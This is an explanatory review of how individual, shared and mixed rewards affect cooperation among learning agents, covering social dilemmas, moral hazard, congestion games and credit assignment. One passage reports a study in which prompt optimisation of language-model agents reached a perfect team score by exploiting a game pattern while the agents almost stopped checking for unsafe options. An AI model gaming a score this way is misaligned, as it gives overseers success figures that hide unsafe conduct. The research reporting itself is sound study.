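# Shared and Individual Rewards in Multi-Agent Learning: Effects on Cooperation

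## What individual and shared rewards are, and why the choice matters

Multi-agent learning is machine learning in which several agents learn at once in the same environment, and each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. The agents may be robots, characters in a simulated world, or language models working for different people. Whoever trains them has to decide whether to reward each agent for its own result, the whole group's result, or some mixture. This choice strongly affects whether the agents cooperate. Agents rewarded only for their own results can use up a common resource, while agents rewarded for the group's result can learn to leave the work to others.

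The problem is becoming practical, because people now give tasks to AI agents that compete with other people's agents for a shared budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The group did worse with separate agents in all four settings. In one, the agents of four to sixteen researchers drew on a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents, which could message one another, reached 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for the single agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual versus shared reward, because the goals came from prompts rather than training and the single agent also saw every request at once. Still, teams of four and eight overtook the single agent when they were given a lead that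 had no jobs of its own and was told to maximise total value. This suggests that separate agents did worse partly because none of them was trying to maximise the total.

### Agents that learn from rewards

In this field, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, usually by giving each possible action a probability, such as a 70% chance of going left. After each action, the environment returns a number called a reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy, often a random one. As it tries different actions, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. The goal is to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. The agent doesn't need to be shown what to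 do, but it only improves at what the reward measures.

With several agents, the standard model is a Markov game. At each step, every agent picks an action, the combined actions determine what happens next, and each agent receives its own reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the main complication, which is that each agent's environment includes the other agents, and they keep changing because they are learning too. An action that earned a high reward earlier may therefore earn a low one now.

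The same review uses football to show how much depends on the reward alone. Players who care only about winning will pass to a better-placed teammate. If each player gets a bonus per goal, some will take the shot themselves. That bonus is still roughly aligned with winning. But if the opposing manager offered a much larger bribe to the first player to score an own goal, each player's interest would directly oppose the team's.

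### Social dilemmas

The last kind of situation is a social dilemma, in which each agent can gain by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The smallest example has two players who each choose once, at the same time. Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Defecting changes neither reward.

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward | Total |
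| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because a defector keeps the 1 that a cooperator gives up. Game theorists call such an action dominant. The second player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

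Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use the same game with 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't change how the payoffs compare. They define a strict social dilemma as one where an agent's cooperation always raises the group's total payoff, but each agent does better for itself by defecting, and every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. They also allow for partial dilemmas, where defecting is better only against some choices by the others. In Stag Hunt, for example, cooperating is better only if the partner also cooperates. One of their real-world examples is farmers routinely giving antibiotics to their animals, which benefits the farmer but spreads resistance to everyone.

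The argument from dominance assumes that players reason about the table, but learning by trial and error also tends to lead to defection. Whatever its partner does, an agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so the algorithm reinforces defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, note that in earlier work with small networks, standard reinforcement learning among several agents often converged to defection. But when the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, can make cooperation the more rewarding choice even for an agent that earns only for itself.

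### Individual, shared and mixed reward

Under individual reward, an agent's reward depends only on what it obtains. Under shared reward, also called team reward, every agent in the group receives the same reward, either the group's total or its average. The total is n times the average in a group of n agents, so the same actions maximise both. A mixed reward is a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and the rewards of others.

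One formula covers the whole range. In the scheme that Willis and colleagues set out in 2023, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the n − 1 others:

new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

Let s be the own share. At s = 1, the second term is zero, leaving only individual reward. At s = 1/n, which is full sharing, each agent gives away (n − 1)/n of its reward, split equally among the n − 1 other agents, so each receives 1/n. Every agent's reward then has weight 1/n, so the new reward is the group average.

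In the two-player game, full sharing means s = 1/2, so each player receives half the total in the table. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the other player does, and therefore adds 1 to the cooperator's own new reward. Defecting is then no longer the better choice. It is still better with an own share of 0.9, because a cooperator loses 0.9 of the 1 it gives up and gets back only a tenth of the 3 it gives, for a net loss of 0.6. The largest own share at which every agent still prefers to cooperate is the game's self-interest level, written s*, which here lies between 1/2 and 0.9.

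The formula redistributes reward without creating or destroying any, so a given set of actions produces the same group total at every value of s. If the total rises after sharing begins, the agents must be behaving differently. The formula also shares costs along with proceeds, but some costs, such as a worker's own effort, never enter the pool. The worker bears all of that cost and receives only part of the benefit, so free-riding, which means withholding effort because one benefits from the others' effort anyway, can remain attractive even under full sharing.

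Many studies use a different dial. They mix the agent's own reward with the group average, giving the average a weight w:

new reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × group average

The group average already contains the agent's own reward, with weight 1/n. Collecting the terms gives the own share:

s = (1 − w) + w/n

Every other agent's reward has weight w/n, which equals (1 − s)/(n − 1), so the two schemes are equivalent. In the second, each agent in effect puts a fraction w of its reward into a common fund that is divided equally, so it gets back 1/n of what it put in. Converting w to s is useful because the same w leaves a different own share in groups of different sizes. A weight of 0.5 on the group average leaves an own share of 0.75 with two agents, 0.6 with five, and 0.505 with a hundred. If a study averages over the other agents only, then s is 1 − w.

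### Three things called "reward"

So far, "reward" has meant the training signal, the number a learning algorithm uses to change an agent's policy. Researchers also use the word for the score by which they judge the group and, with language models, for a payoff they describe in a prompt. They often present results about one of these as results about another.

Agents need not receive the score used to evaluate them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on rewards shared at various values of s, then compared the runs by collective return, the sum of all the agents' original rewards. An agent with s = 1 learns only from its own original reward and never receives that sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a general version of this separation, in which a designer has the goal, a separate agent does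 the learning, and the designer may observe things that the agent does not.

There is also more than one reasonable way to score a group's performance. Du and colleagues list the sum of rewards, the reward of the worst-off agent, and measures of inequality that can accompany either. A group in which one agent takes nearly all the reward may score very well on the sum but very badly on the other two.

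A perfect score does not establish that agents cooperated as the designer intended. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game in which each agent chooses among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay and give up the chance of a reward of its own. It can then post a warning. Malenfant applied GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts to raise a score, to the model Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid to look fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The rewritten prompt relied on a pattern in the game, which was that the option with the highest visible value was the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success dropped to 12.5% under one change and to zero under another.

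A stated payoff is different again because the model does not learn from it. The researcher writes in the prompt that a certain choice will earn or cost a given number of points, and the model answers. Its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, do not change. How much the payoff affects the answer depends on the model's earlier training and on how it interprets the prompt.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the size of the payoffs changes how language models play. Five commercial models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers multiplied all the stated penalties by a constant, from 0.01 up to 1,000. This leaves every comparison between actions unchanged, so an agent that only minimized its penalties should have played the same way at every scale. All five models changed their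 play. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the scales, and Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%. Each prompt also described the agent as either cooperative or selfish, and at every scale two of the models cooperated more when described as selfish than when described as cooperative.

Not every change of wording has such effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, as a story about a community project. The model Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94.0% of the maximum with the story and 93.5% with the original text, while o1-mini contributed somewhat more with the story but still leaned towards defection. The story version ran only once, so this is weak evidence that stated payoffs work reliably.

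Misunderstanding the payoff does not explain the whole gap. In another of Malenfant's experiments, a model had to choose between a helpful action and one that earned it more reward. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 identified the higher-reward action every time Malenfant checked. Yet when helping meant less reward for themselves, Opus 4.8 still helped in 46.3% of decisions and Fable 5 in 97.9%. Malenfant concludes that understanding a payoff, acting on it and being willing to cooperate are "distinct properties".

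Evidence about stated payoffs therefore need not carry over to training. Reinforcement learning on those same payoffs would have pushed the models away from the helpful action each time it lowered their own payoff, whereas stating the payoffs in a prompt does not. It is just as unsafe to apply evidence from training to stated payoffs. An agent in training can fail to cooperate under a good reward because it never discovers how its own actions affected that reward, while a model that reads the payoffs in its prompt does not have to discover them.

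### Does cooperation pay, and can the agent learn that it does?

The evidence on training signals addresses two questions, whether the reward makes cooperation worthwhile for the agent and whether the agent can learn this from the reward it receives. Both go back at least to 1999, when *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* observed that rewarding every agent for the group's result aligns their incentives, but that an agent in a large system may have difficulty telling how its own actions affect that result.

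The 1999 paper called the first property being "factored" and the second "learnability", and later work has kept both terms. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a reward as highly factored if changes that benefit the agent also benefit the group, and as highly learnable if it depends more on the agent's own actions than on everyone else's. *COSAC* (2026) defines a reward as fully factored if, when one agent switches actions and the others' actions stay fixed, the change in its reward always has the same sign as the change in the team's reward. This must hold for every possible switch and every combination of the others' actions.

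In the two-player game, switching from defection to cooperation raises the total by 2. Under individual reward, the switch lowers the agent's reward by 1, so the signs differ and the reward is not factored. Under full sharing, it raises the agent's reward by 1, so the signs match.

Under full sharing, learnability falls as groups grow. Suppose a hundred agents play the same game, and each can give up 1 unit of reward to give another agent 3. A single act of cooperation raises the group's average reward by only 0.02, which can easily be hidden by ordinary variation in what the other 99 agents do. Working out how much each agent's action contributed is called the credit assignment problem. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, also from 1999, predicted this difficulty in a simulation of 168 agents deciding whether to visit a bar with limited room, if all of them received the group's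 reward.

An agent under a shared reward may therefore be idle for either of two reasons. It may be free-riding, because effort carries a private penalty greater than what the agent gains from the shared reward. Or it may be what researchers call a lazy agent, which would benefit from effort but has not learned this because it receives the reward whatever it does. The two look the same from outside, but a free-rider needs a reward that outweighs its penalty, while a lazy agent needs a signal that shows its own contribution.

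## Game theory: when sharing makes cooperation worthwhile

When the players know a game's payoffs, arithmetic settles whether sharing makes cooperation worthwhile. In the two-player game, let cooperating cost a player c and give the other player b. A cooperator with own share s bears a fraction s of its cost and receives a fraction 1 − s of what the other player gains. Cooperating therefore changes its new reward by

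(1 − s) × b − s × c

which is positive when

s < b/(b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit, called the game's self-interest level s*, is 3/4. At 3/4, a cooperator loses 0.75 and gets 0.75 back, so it is indifferent. Below 3/4, it gets back more than it loses whatever the other player does, so cooperation is dominant. Willis and colleagues point out that repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't change the limit. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so rational players treat it as a single game. Knowing this, they treat the round before it the same way, and so on back to the first.

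The limit falls as the group grows. If a cooperator in a group of n gives b in total to the others, it gets back only (1 − s)/(n − 1) of that, and the condition becomes

s < b/(b + (n − 1) × c)

For three players the limit is 3/5. For a hundred it is about 0.03, close to full sharing at 0.01.

Some of this drop comes from sending rewards to the wrong agents. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, each of whom can cooperate by giving 3 to the next player. If the players split the rewards they share equally between the other two, each can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward. If each instead shares only with the player whose action affects it, each can keep 3/4. This 3/4 limit holds for a ring of any size. Targeting doesn't help when each player's cooperation benefits all the others equally, so the limit for three players in that case stays at 3/5.

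In a public goods game, each of n players has 1 unit and decides whether to pay it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by k, which lies between 1 and n, and divides it equally. A contribution of 1 brings every player k/n. Since everyone already receives the same proceeds, exchanging rewards afterwards leaves the contributor's proceeds at k/n. Only its cost changes, from 1 to s. Contributing therefore pays when

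s < k/n

With four players and k = 2, contributing is worthwhile for an agent only if it keeps less than half of its own reward. Moderate sharing can also produce moderate cooperation. In a variant that Willis and colleagues analysed in 2025, the first part of each contribution earns a higher multiplier than the rest. With four players and multipliers of 3 and 2, players who keep between 50% and 75% of their own reward find it worthwhile to contribute only the first part. Those who keep less than 50% contribute everything.

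### Costs that stay with the agent

These calculations pool net rewards (proceeds minus costs). Groups often pool only the proceeds, which is the main reason a shared reward can fail to make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows what happens to an agent that contributes 1 when n = 4 and k = 2.

| What the group shares equally | Proceeds the contributor receives | Cost the contributor bears | Change in its reward |
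| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net rewards | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Proceeds only | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A contribution gains the group 1 in total, whether its cost is shared or private. If the group pools net rewards, the contributor gets a quarter of that gain. If the cost stays private, the contributor loses 0.5, so it withholds and lets the others contribute. Sharing the proceeds further can't fix this, because the group already splits them equally.

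More generally, suppose an effort costs an agent c and is worth v to a group of n agents. The group benefits when v is greater than c. If the agent bears the whole cost but receives only v/n, it benefits only when v is greater than n × c. In a group of four, the effort must be worth more than four times its cost before the agent will make it, and in a group of a hundred, more than a hundred times.

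A loss influences a trained agent only if it reduces the reward the agent learns from. An agent that stops collecting apples to clean a river gives up some reward, but under full sharing all agents split that loss equally. An agent bears a loss alone when the designer divides the group's reward and then subtracts a separate penalty from each agent's share, for instance for the energy its motors use. Two systems that both use a "team reward" can therefore give their agents opposite incentives.

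### Holmström's theorem

Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when someone takes an action that others cannot observe and bears only part of its consequences. Bengt Holmström worked out the theory for groups in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981; journal version 1982). He connected free-riding to budget balance, the requirement that a team divide exactly what it produces.

Equal shares obviously leave each member with too little reason to work. But a team could try many other rules, with unequal shares, bonuses for reaching a target, or fines. Holmström proved that none of them induces the efficient efforts if the budget must balance at every level of output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions:

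- There are at least two agents, and each chooses an effort that nobody else can observe.
- Pay depends only on the team's total output.
- Output rises with each agent's effort, with constant or diminishing returns, and chance plays no part in it.
- Each agent cares about its pay minus the cost of its effort. That cost rises with effort, at a constant or increasing rate.
- The efforts that maximise output minus total cost are above zero for every agent and leave a surplus.

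Under these assumptions, no budget-balancing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

For example, four agents might all start at their efficient efforts. A small extra effort then adds about as much to output as it costs, since otherwise more or less effort would be better. So an agent that slacks until output falls by 1 also saves about 1 in effort costs. To deter this, the rule must cut that agent's pay by at least 1. But the team sees only the lower output and cannot tell who slacked, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by at least 1, for a total of at least 4. Under budget balance, the total cut can be only 1, because output fell by only 1.

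Teams can get around the theorem by giving up budget balance. Border describes a rule that pays each member a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Suppose four members each bear an effort cost of 20 to produce 100 together. If each is paid 24 when output reaches 100, each ends up 4 better off than by doing nothing, and a member who slacks even slightly loses the whole payment. The team produces 100 and pays out 96. Holmström saw a role here for an owner who does not work in the team but keeps whatever the members are not paid.

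This solution has practical weaknesses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that after a shortfall the members would all prefer to cancel the contract and share the output, while an outsider who collects the output benefits when they fall short. The harsh group penalty also stops working when the link between effort and output is uncertain, according to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*.

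Rasmusen also found a way to balance the budget if the agents dislike risk enough or can lose enough. After a shortfall, a lottery takes a large sum from one agent and divides it among the others, or takes from everyone except one winner. Agents who fear the lottery keep working, so it is never held. This is unlikely to help with standard reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises its expected reward is indifferent between a gamble and its average value.

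The designer of a simulation has a much simpler option, because training rewards are only numbers and don't have to add up to what the group produced. In the example with n = 4 and k = 2, the designer could give every agent the whole pot instead of a quarter of it. Contributing would then bring an agent 2 at a private cost of 1, for a gain of 1. So when a cost stays private, rewarding each agent with the group's total can make contributing worthwhile even where the group's average would not. Holmström's theorem still applies where rewards represent something scarce, such as money or computing time that the agents' owners must transfer to one another. Outside training, Malenfant has used the same comparison between an agent's share of the benefit and its private cost to test language models.

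### Why aligned interests may not be enough

Rasmusen also notes that efficient effort may not be the only equilibrium under these contracts. A member who expects someone else to slack may see no point in working. The stag hunt illustrates this problem without any private costs. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting hares, which either can catch alone.

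| First hunter | Second hunter | Individual rewards | Reward to each under full sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | Stag | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hares | 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
| Hares | Stag | 3 and 0 | 1.5 |
| Hares | Hares | 3 and 3 | 3 |

Under individual reward, a hunter whose partner goes for the stag should do the same and get 4 instead of 3. If the partner hunts hares, the hunter should hunt hares too. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares together are therefore both stable. Both remain stable under full sharing, even though the hunters then have identical interests. If both are hunting hares and one switches to the stag, each hunter's reward falls from 3 to 1.5. Neither hunter can improve the result alone, so the pair can get stuck on hares.

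Sharing does make hunting the stag less risky. Under individual reward, choosing the stag is worthwhile only if a hunter believes its partner will choose it too with a probability above 75%. Under full sharing, that threshold falls to 37.5%, because the hunter receives half of any hares its partner catches.

In other versions of the stag hunt, sharing removes the bad outcome. Suppose two hare hunters get in each other's way and catch only 1 each, while a lone hare hunter still catches 3. If one of the two switches to the stag, it catches nothing, but the pair's total rises from 2 to 3. With an own share below 2/3, hunting the stag is better whatever the partner does. Willis and colleagues report the same limit for their stag hunt. They also prove that full sharing makes cooperation dominant in every game that meets their definition of a social dilemma. That definition requires that an agent's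 cooperation always raise the group's total. The hunt in the table fails this condition because a lone stag hunter lowers the total from 6 to 3.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed an earlier measure with a weaker requirement. They add α times the group's total to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α (strictly, the limiting value) at which some Nash equilibrium without randomisation gives the highest possible total. The stag hunt in the table has a selfishness level of zero because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium and gives the highest total, even though the game also has a worse equilibrium.

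To calculate the level, Apt and Schäfer start from the best outcome and divide what a player gains by deviating by what the group loses. In the two-player game, a defector gains 1 and the group loses 2, so the level is 1/2. In the public goods game with n = 4 and k = 2, a player that withholds gains 0.5 and the group loses 1, which is again 1/2. These results agree with the self-interest levels. Adding α times the total gives a player's own reward a weight of 1 + α and every other reward a weight of α, so the own share is

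s = (1 + α)/(1 + n × α)

For α = 1/2 this is 3/4 with two players and 1/2 with four.

The two measures give different impressions of large groups. Apt and Schäfer's formula for the public goods game is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1), which for k = 2 rises with the number of players but never reaches 1. Even in a group of a thousand, cooperation is worthwhile for an agent that gives each other agent's reward half the weight of its own. But because there are 999 others, its own share has to fall below k/n = 0.002. An agent with a very low own share may therefore care only moderately about any particular other agent.

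Apt and Schäfer list the tragedy of the commons, in which players overuse a shared resource, among the games whose selfishness level is infinite. In a simple version, four agents each decide how much to take, and each unit yields 1 minus the total amount that everyone takes. The group does best when total use is 0.5. Near that point, taking slightly more barely lowers the group's total reward but clearly raises the taker's own, so any own share above 1/n leaves some temptation to take more.

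| Own share | Total use at equilibrium | Group's total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (individual reward) | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1/4 (full sharing) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Only full sharing reaches the best total, but an own share of 1/2 achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement. Partial sharing can therefore help even when the selfishness level is infinite. When agents can cooperate to different degrees, their behaviour may improve gradually as they share more, without a sharp threshold.

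### When concern for the group makes the worst outcome worse

Sharing can also create bad equilibria that individual reward would rule out. The standard examples are congestion games, in which players choose among resources such as roads, and the cost of using each resource rises with the number of players using it. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost.

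Caragiannis and colleagues found in 2010 that altruism can raise this ratio. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restate the result for players who give weight 1 − α to their own cost and α to the total cost. When costs rise linearly with the number of users, the worst possible ratio is

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

Selfish players (α = 0) can end up with 2.5 times the lowest possible cost, and players who care only about the total (α = 1) with 3 times. The bound is tight, so no smaller number would cover every game of this kind.

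An example with two drivers shows how this happens. Each has a short route over their own bridge and a long route over the other driver's bridge, followed by a 3-minute detour. Crossing a bridge takes 2 minutes if one car uses it and 4 minutes if both do. If both drivers take their short routes, each trip takes 2 minutes. If both take their long routes, each still has a bridge to themselves, but the detour makes each trip 5 minutes long.

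Suppose both drivers start on the long routes, which take 5 minutes each. If one switches to its short route, it meets the other car on the bridge. Its own trip falls to 4 minutes, while the other driver's rises to 7. A selfish driver switches, the other then switches too, and the total falls to 4 minutes. A driver that cares about the total does not switch, because switching alone would raise the total from 10 minutes to 11. Both therefore remain on the long routes, and their total is 2.5 times the lowest possible. With a 4-minute detour, switching alone would leave the total unchanged at 12 minutes, so the long routes are still an equilibrium and the ratio is exactly 3.

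The general reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that an altruistic player accepts more situations as stable because it considers the effects its move can have on many others. The additional stable situations include both bad and good ones, and the upper bound that Chen and colleagues prove for the best equilibrium falls from 2 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1.

The effect is even larger in games where users split the fixed cost of a facility. Suppose ten firms share a facility that costs 100, and another would cost only 1. A selfish firm would switch, because its share of the first facility is 10. A firm that cares only about the group's total cost would stay, because switching alone would raise that total from 100 to 101. It would stay however expensive the first facility was. For n players, the bound in these games is n/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1.

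Altruism doesn't always have this effect. If each player chooses one resource from the same set and costs are linear, the worst-case ratio falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 for players who care only about the total cost. In *Altruism and its impact on the price of anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) also prove bounds that improve with altruism for such games with very many small players. All of these figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, so they don't show that altruistic players usually do worse.

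The drivers have a coordination problem, which a public plan can solve. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci consider players who know the best plan and judge the harm they do to others as if those others were following it. If players weigh this harm equally with their own delay, every equilibrium is optimal. In the example, the plan puts both drivers on their short routes. Each driver therefore expects the other to be on a different bridge, sees no harm in switching to its own short route, and switches.

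### From reasoning players to learners

Most of these results assume that players know the payoffs and can work out their best choice. Chen and colleagues, however, show that the bound for linear congestion games also holds when players adapt over many rounds, as long as each does about as well on average as it would have with its best fixed action. Neural networks that learn together generally aren't guaranteed to do this well. A simulated commons also has no small payoff table from which to calculate s*, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents.

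The size of the incentive also matters when agents have to learn. With an own share of 0.74, just below the limit, an agent in the two-player game gains 0.04 by cooperating. A player that can read the payoff table will cooperate for 0.04 as readily as for 1, but a learning agent may not detect so small a difference.

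## Learning theory: what a shared reward tells each agent

The more a learning agent's reward varies for other reasons, the harder it is for the agent to detect small effects of its own actions. Some of that variation comes from chance in the environment, and some comes from other agents trying different actions as they learn. Under a shared reward, each agent's reward includes the variation in everyone's results.

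### How noise grows with the group

Suppose an action raises an agent's own reward by d. Each agent's reward also varies randomly and independently, and the typical size of that variation (its standard deviation) is v. Under individual reward, the agent has to detect an effect of d in noise of size v. Under full sharing, it receives the average of n rewards, so the effect shrinks to d/n. The noise shrinks too, because independent variations partly cancel, but only to v/√n. The ratio of effect to noise is therefore

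(d/n) / (v/√n) = d/(v × √n)

An agent can reduce the noise by repeating an action m times and averaging the results, which divides the noise by √m. To offset the √n in the ratio, m has to grow in proportion to n. The table shows how many trials an agent needs before the noise falls to half the effect, with d = 1 and v = 2.

| Agents sharing the reward | Effect of the action | Noise in one trial | Trials needed |
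| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1,600 |

Rewarding every agent with the group's total instead of its average doesn't speed up learning here, though it can make an action worthwhile when it lowers the agent's own reward. With a hundred agents, the effect of one agent's action returns to 1, but the noise rises to 20, so the agent still needs 1,600 trials. If the random variation affects all agents equally, as bad weather might, averaging their rewards doesn't reduce it, so the noise stays at 2 and the agent needs 160,000 trials.

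In a social dilemma this can favour defection. In the earlier example, each of a hundred agents can give up 1 to give another agent 3. With the same independent noise, an agent needs 16 trials under individual reward to learn that cooperating lowers its reward by 1, but 400 trials under full sharing to learn that cooperating raises its reward by 0.02. It therefore learns to cooperate under full sharing 25 times more slowly than it learns to defect under individual reward.

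The same problem affects neural networks. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating its gradient, the direction of change that would raise the reward fastest. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the variance of each agent's estimate (the square of its noise) into one part from the agent's own exploration and one from each of the other N − 1 agents. The data used for each update must therefore grow with the number of agents to keep the error constant.

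### A limit on learning from the group's reward alone

In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that sees only the group's reward needs a number of trials that grows almost in proportion to the number of agents.

Their hard case has a single round and no randomness in the rewards. Each of n agents has two actions, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. After each trial, the learner sees only the average, which reveals how many agents chose correctly but not which ones. The average can take n + 1 different values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records, and a learner without randomness can end up with at most that many different policies. If chance decides which actions are right, the probability that any given policy is close to the best falls exponentially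 with n. The learner therefore needs enough trials for the number of possible records to grow exponentially too. To come within 0.05 of the best average reward, it needs at least

m = (0.32 × n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1)

This comes to at least 7 trials for a hundred agents and about 2,800 for a hundred thousand. Bagnell and Ng give the example of a road network with 100,000 traffic lights, where a trial takes a day. They say learning would take on the order of 100,000 days, but the formula implies only that it would take at least about 2,800, which is still more than seven years.

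The limit holds even for a central learner that chooses every agent's action and remembers all the choices, so better communication wouldn't remove it. But if each agent's own reward were visible, two trials, one for each action, would be enough for any number of agents.

For a much wider class of problems, Bagnell and Ng proved that the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of n if the learner sees each agent's local reward. They assume that only a limited number of neighbours directly influence each agent, that the learner knows who those neighbours are, and that it has a way of exploring that tries every action often enough in every local situation. The learner estimates each agent's rewards and how its situation changes, then computes the best policy for the whole group, which can require a lot of computation. The growth is logarithmic because the chance of a bad estimate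 falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials are enough to keep many more estimates accurate.

The learner in this result uses individual rewards as information but still maximises the group's average, so the result doesn't show that individual reward is better. Training each agent to maximise its own reward is a different procedure, and it can lead to defection.

Bagnell and Ng also tested a reward closer to an individual one, where each agent learns from the rewards in its own neighbourhood. They simulated a ring of computers in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed, and the agents decide when to reboot. With neighbourhood rewards, the agents needed about the same number of examples at every size tested, up to more than a hundred agents. With the global reward, the number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the group. But they warn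 that the neighbourhood version isn't guaranteed to find the best cooperative policy.

### Lazy agents and free-riders

Suppose four agents each receive the team's average reward, and one agent's effort would add 2 to the team total, raising each agent's reward by 0.5. An agent that stays idle is lazy if the effort carries no penalty, and free-riding if it carries a private penalty of 1.

With more experience, a lazy agent may eventually detect the gain from working and start to work, while a free-rider only gets better evidence that it earns more reward by staying idle. A designer can tell them apart by making the agent work in some randomly chosen trials, holding the other agents' policies fixed, and comparing its training reward, after all penalties, with its reward in the remaining trials. If the reward is higher when the agent works, the agent is lazy.

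Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the term "lazy agent" and described a cause other than noise. They trained pairs of agents in small mazes on a team reward. When a single network controlled both agents, it could learn a policy in which one worked and the other did little. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's unskilled exploration interferes with it and lowers the team's reward, which discourages the second agent from learning.

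Their example is a football team rewarded for goals. If the better player scores from 30% of its shots and the weaker from 10%, the team loses an average of 0.2 goals each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to its partner. The weaker player learns not to shoot, even if practice would have made it just as good. Its estimate of a shot's value is correct for its present skill, so the test for laziness has to last long enough for the agent to improve.

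Agents that learn separately have another problem. A teammate that an agent can't see may earn the reward, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever that agent happened to be doing. Sunehag and colleagues addressed this with a network that learns to write the team's expected reward as a sum of parts, one for each agent, each based on what that agent observes. The network performed much better than both the single controller and the separate learners.

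### The climbing game

As in the stag hunt, agents with identical rewards can get stuck on a poor result even without noise or private costs. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) used the climbing game to show how learning leads agents to such a result. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table.

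| First agent's action | Second agent plays b0 | Second agent plays b1 | Second agent plays b2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The highest shared reward is 11, which the agents get by choosing a0 and b0. But early in training, each agent's partner acts almost at random. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the first agent's average reward in this situation as −6.3 for a0, −7.7 for a1 and 3.7 for a2. The second agent's third action also has its highest average reward. Both agents therefore move towards their third actions, which together give a reward of 5.

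In Claus and Boutilier's run, the second agent then discovered that b1 earns a reward of 6 against a2. After it switched, the first agent discovered that a1 earns 7 against b1. They stayed with a1 and b1 because an agent that tries for the 11 alone gets −30. If the partner plays only b0 and b1, a0 is the first agent's best action only when the partner plays b0 more than about 77% of the time.

Claus and Boutilier compared agents that learned only the value of their own actions with agents that observed their partner and learned the value of every pair of actions. The extra information made little difference, because the agents that had it still judged each of their own actions by its average payoff against the partner's usual behaviour. Claus and Boutilier proved that, if exploration declines suitably, both kinds of agent almost surely reach an equilibrium, but it need not be the best one.

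More data doesn't solve this either. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) notes that in most games of this type, the true gradient points away from the best outcome at the start of training, so even an agent that estimates it perfectly will move in the wrong direction.

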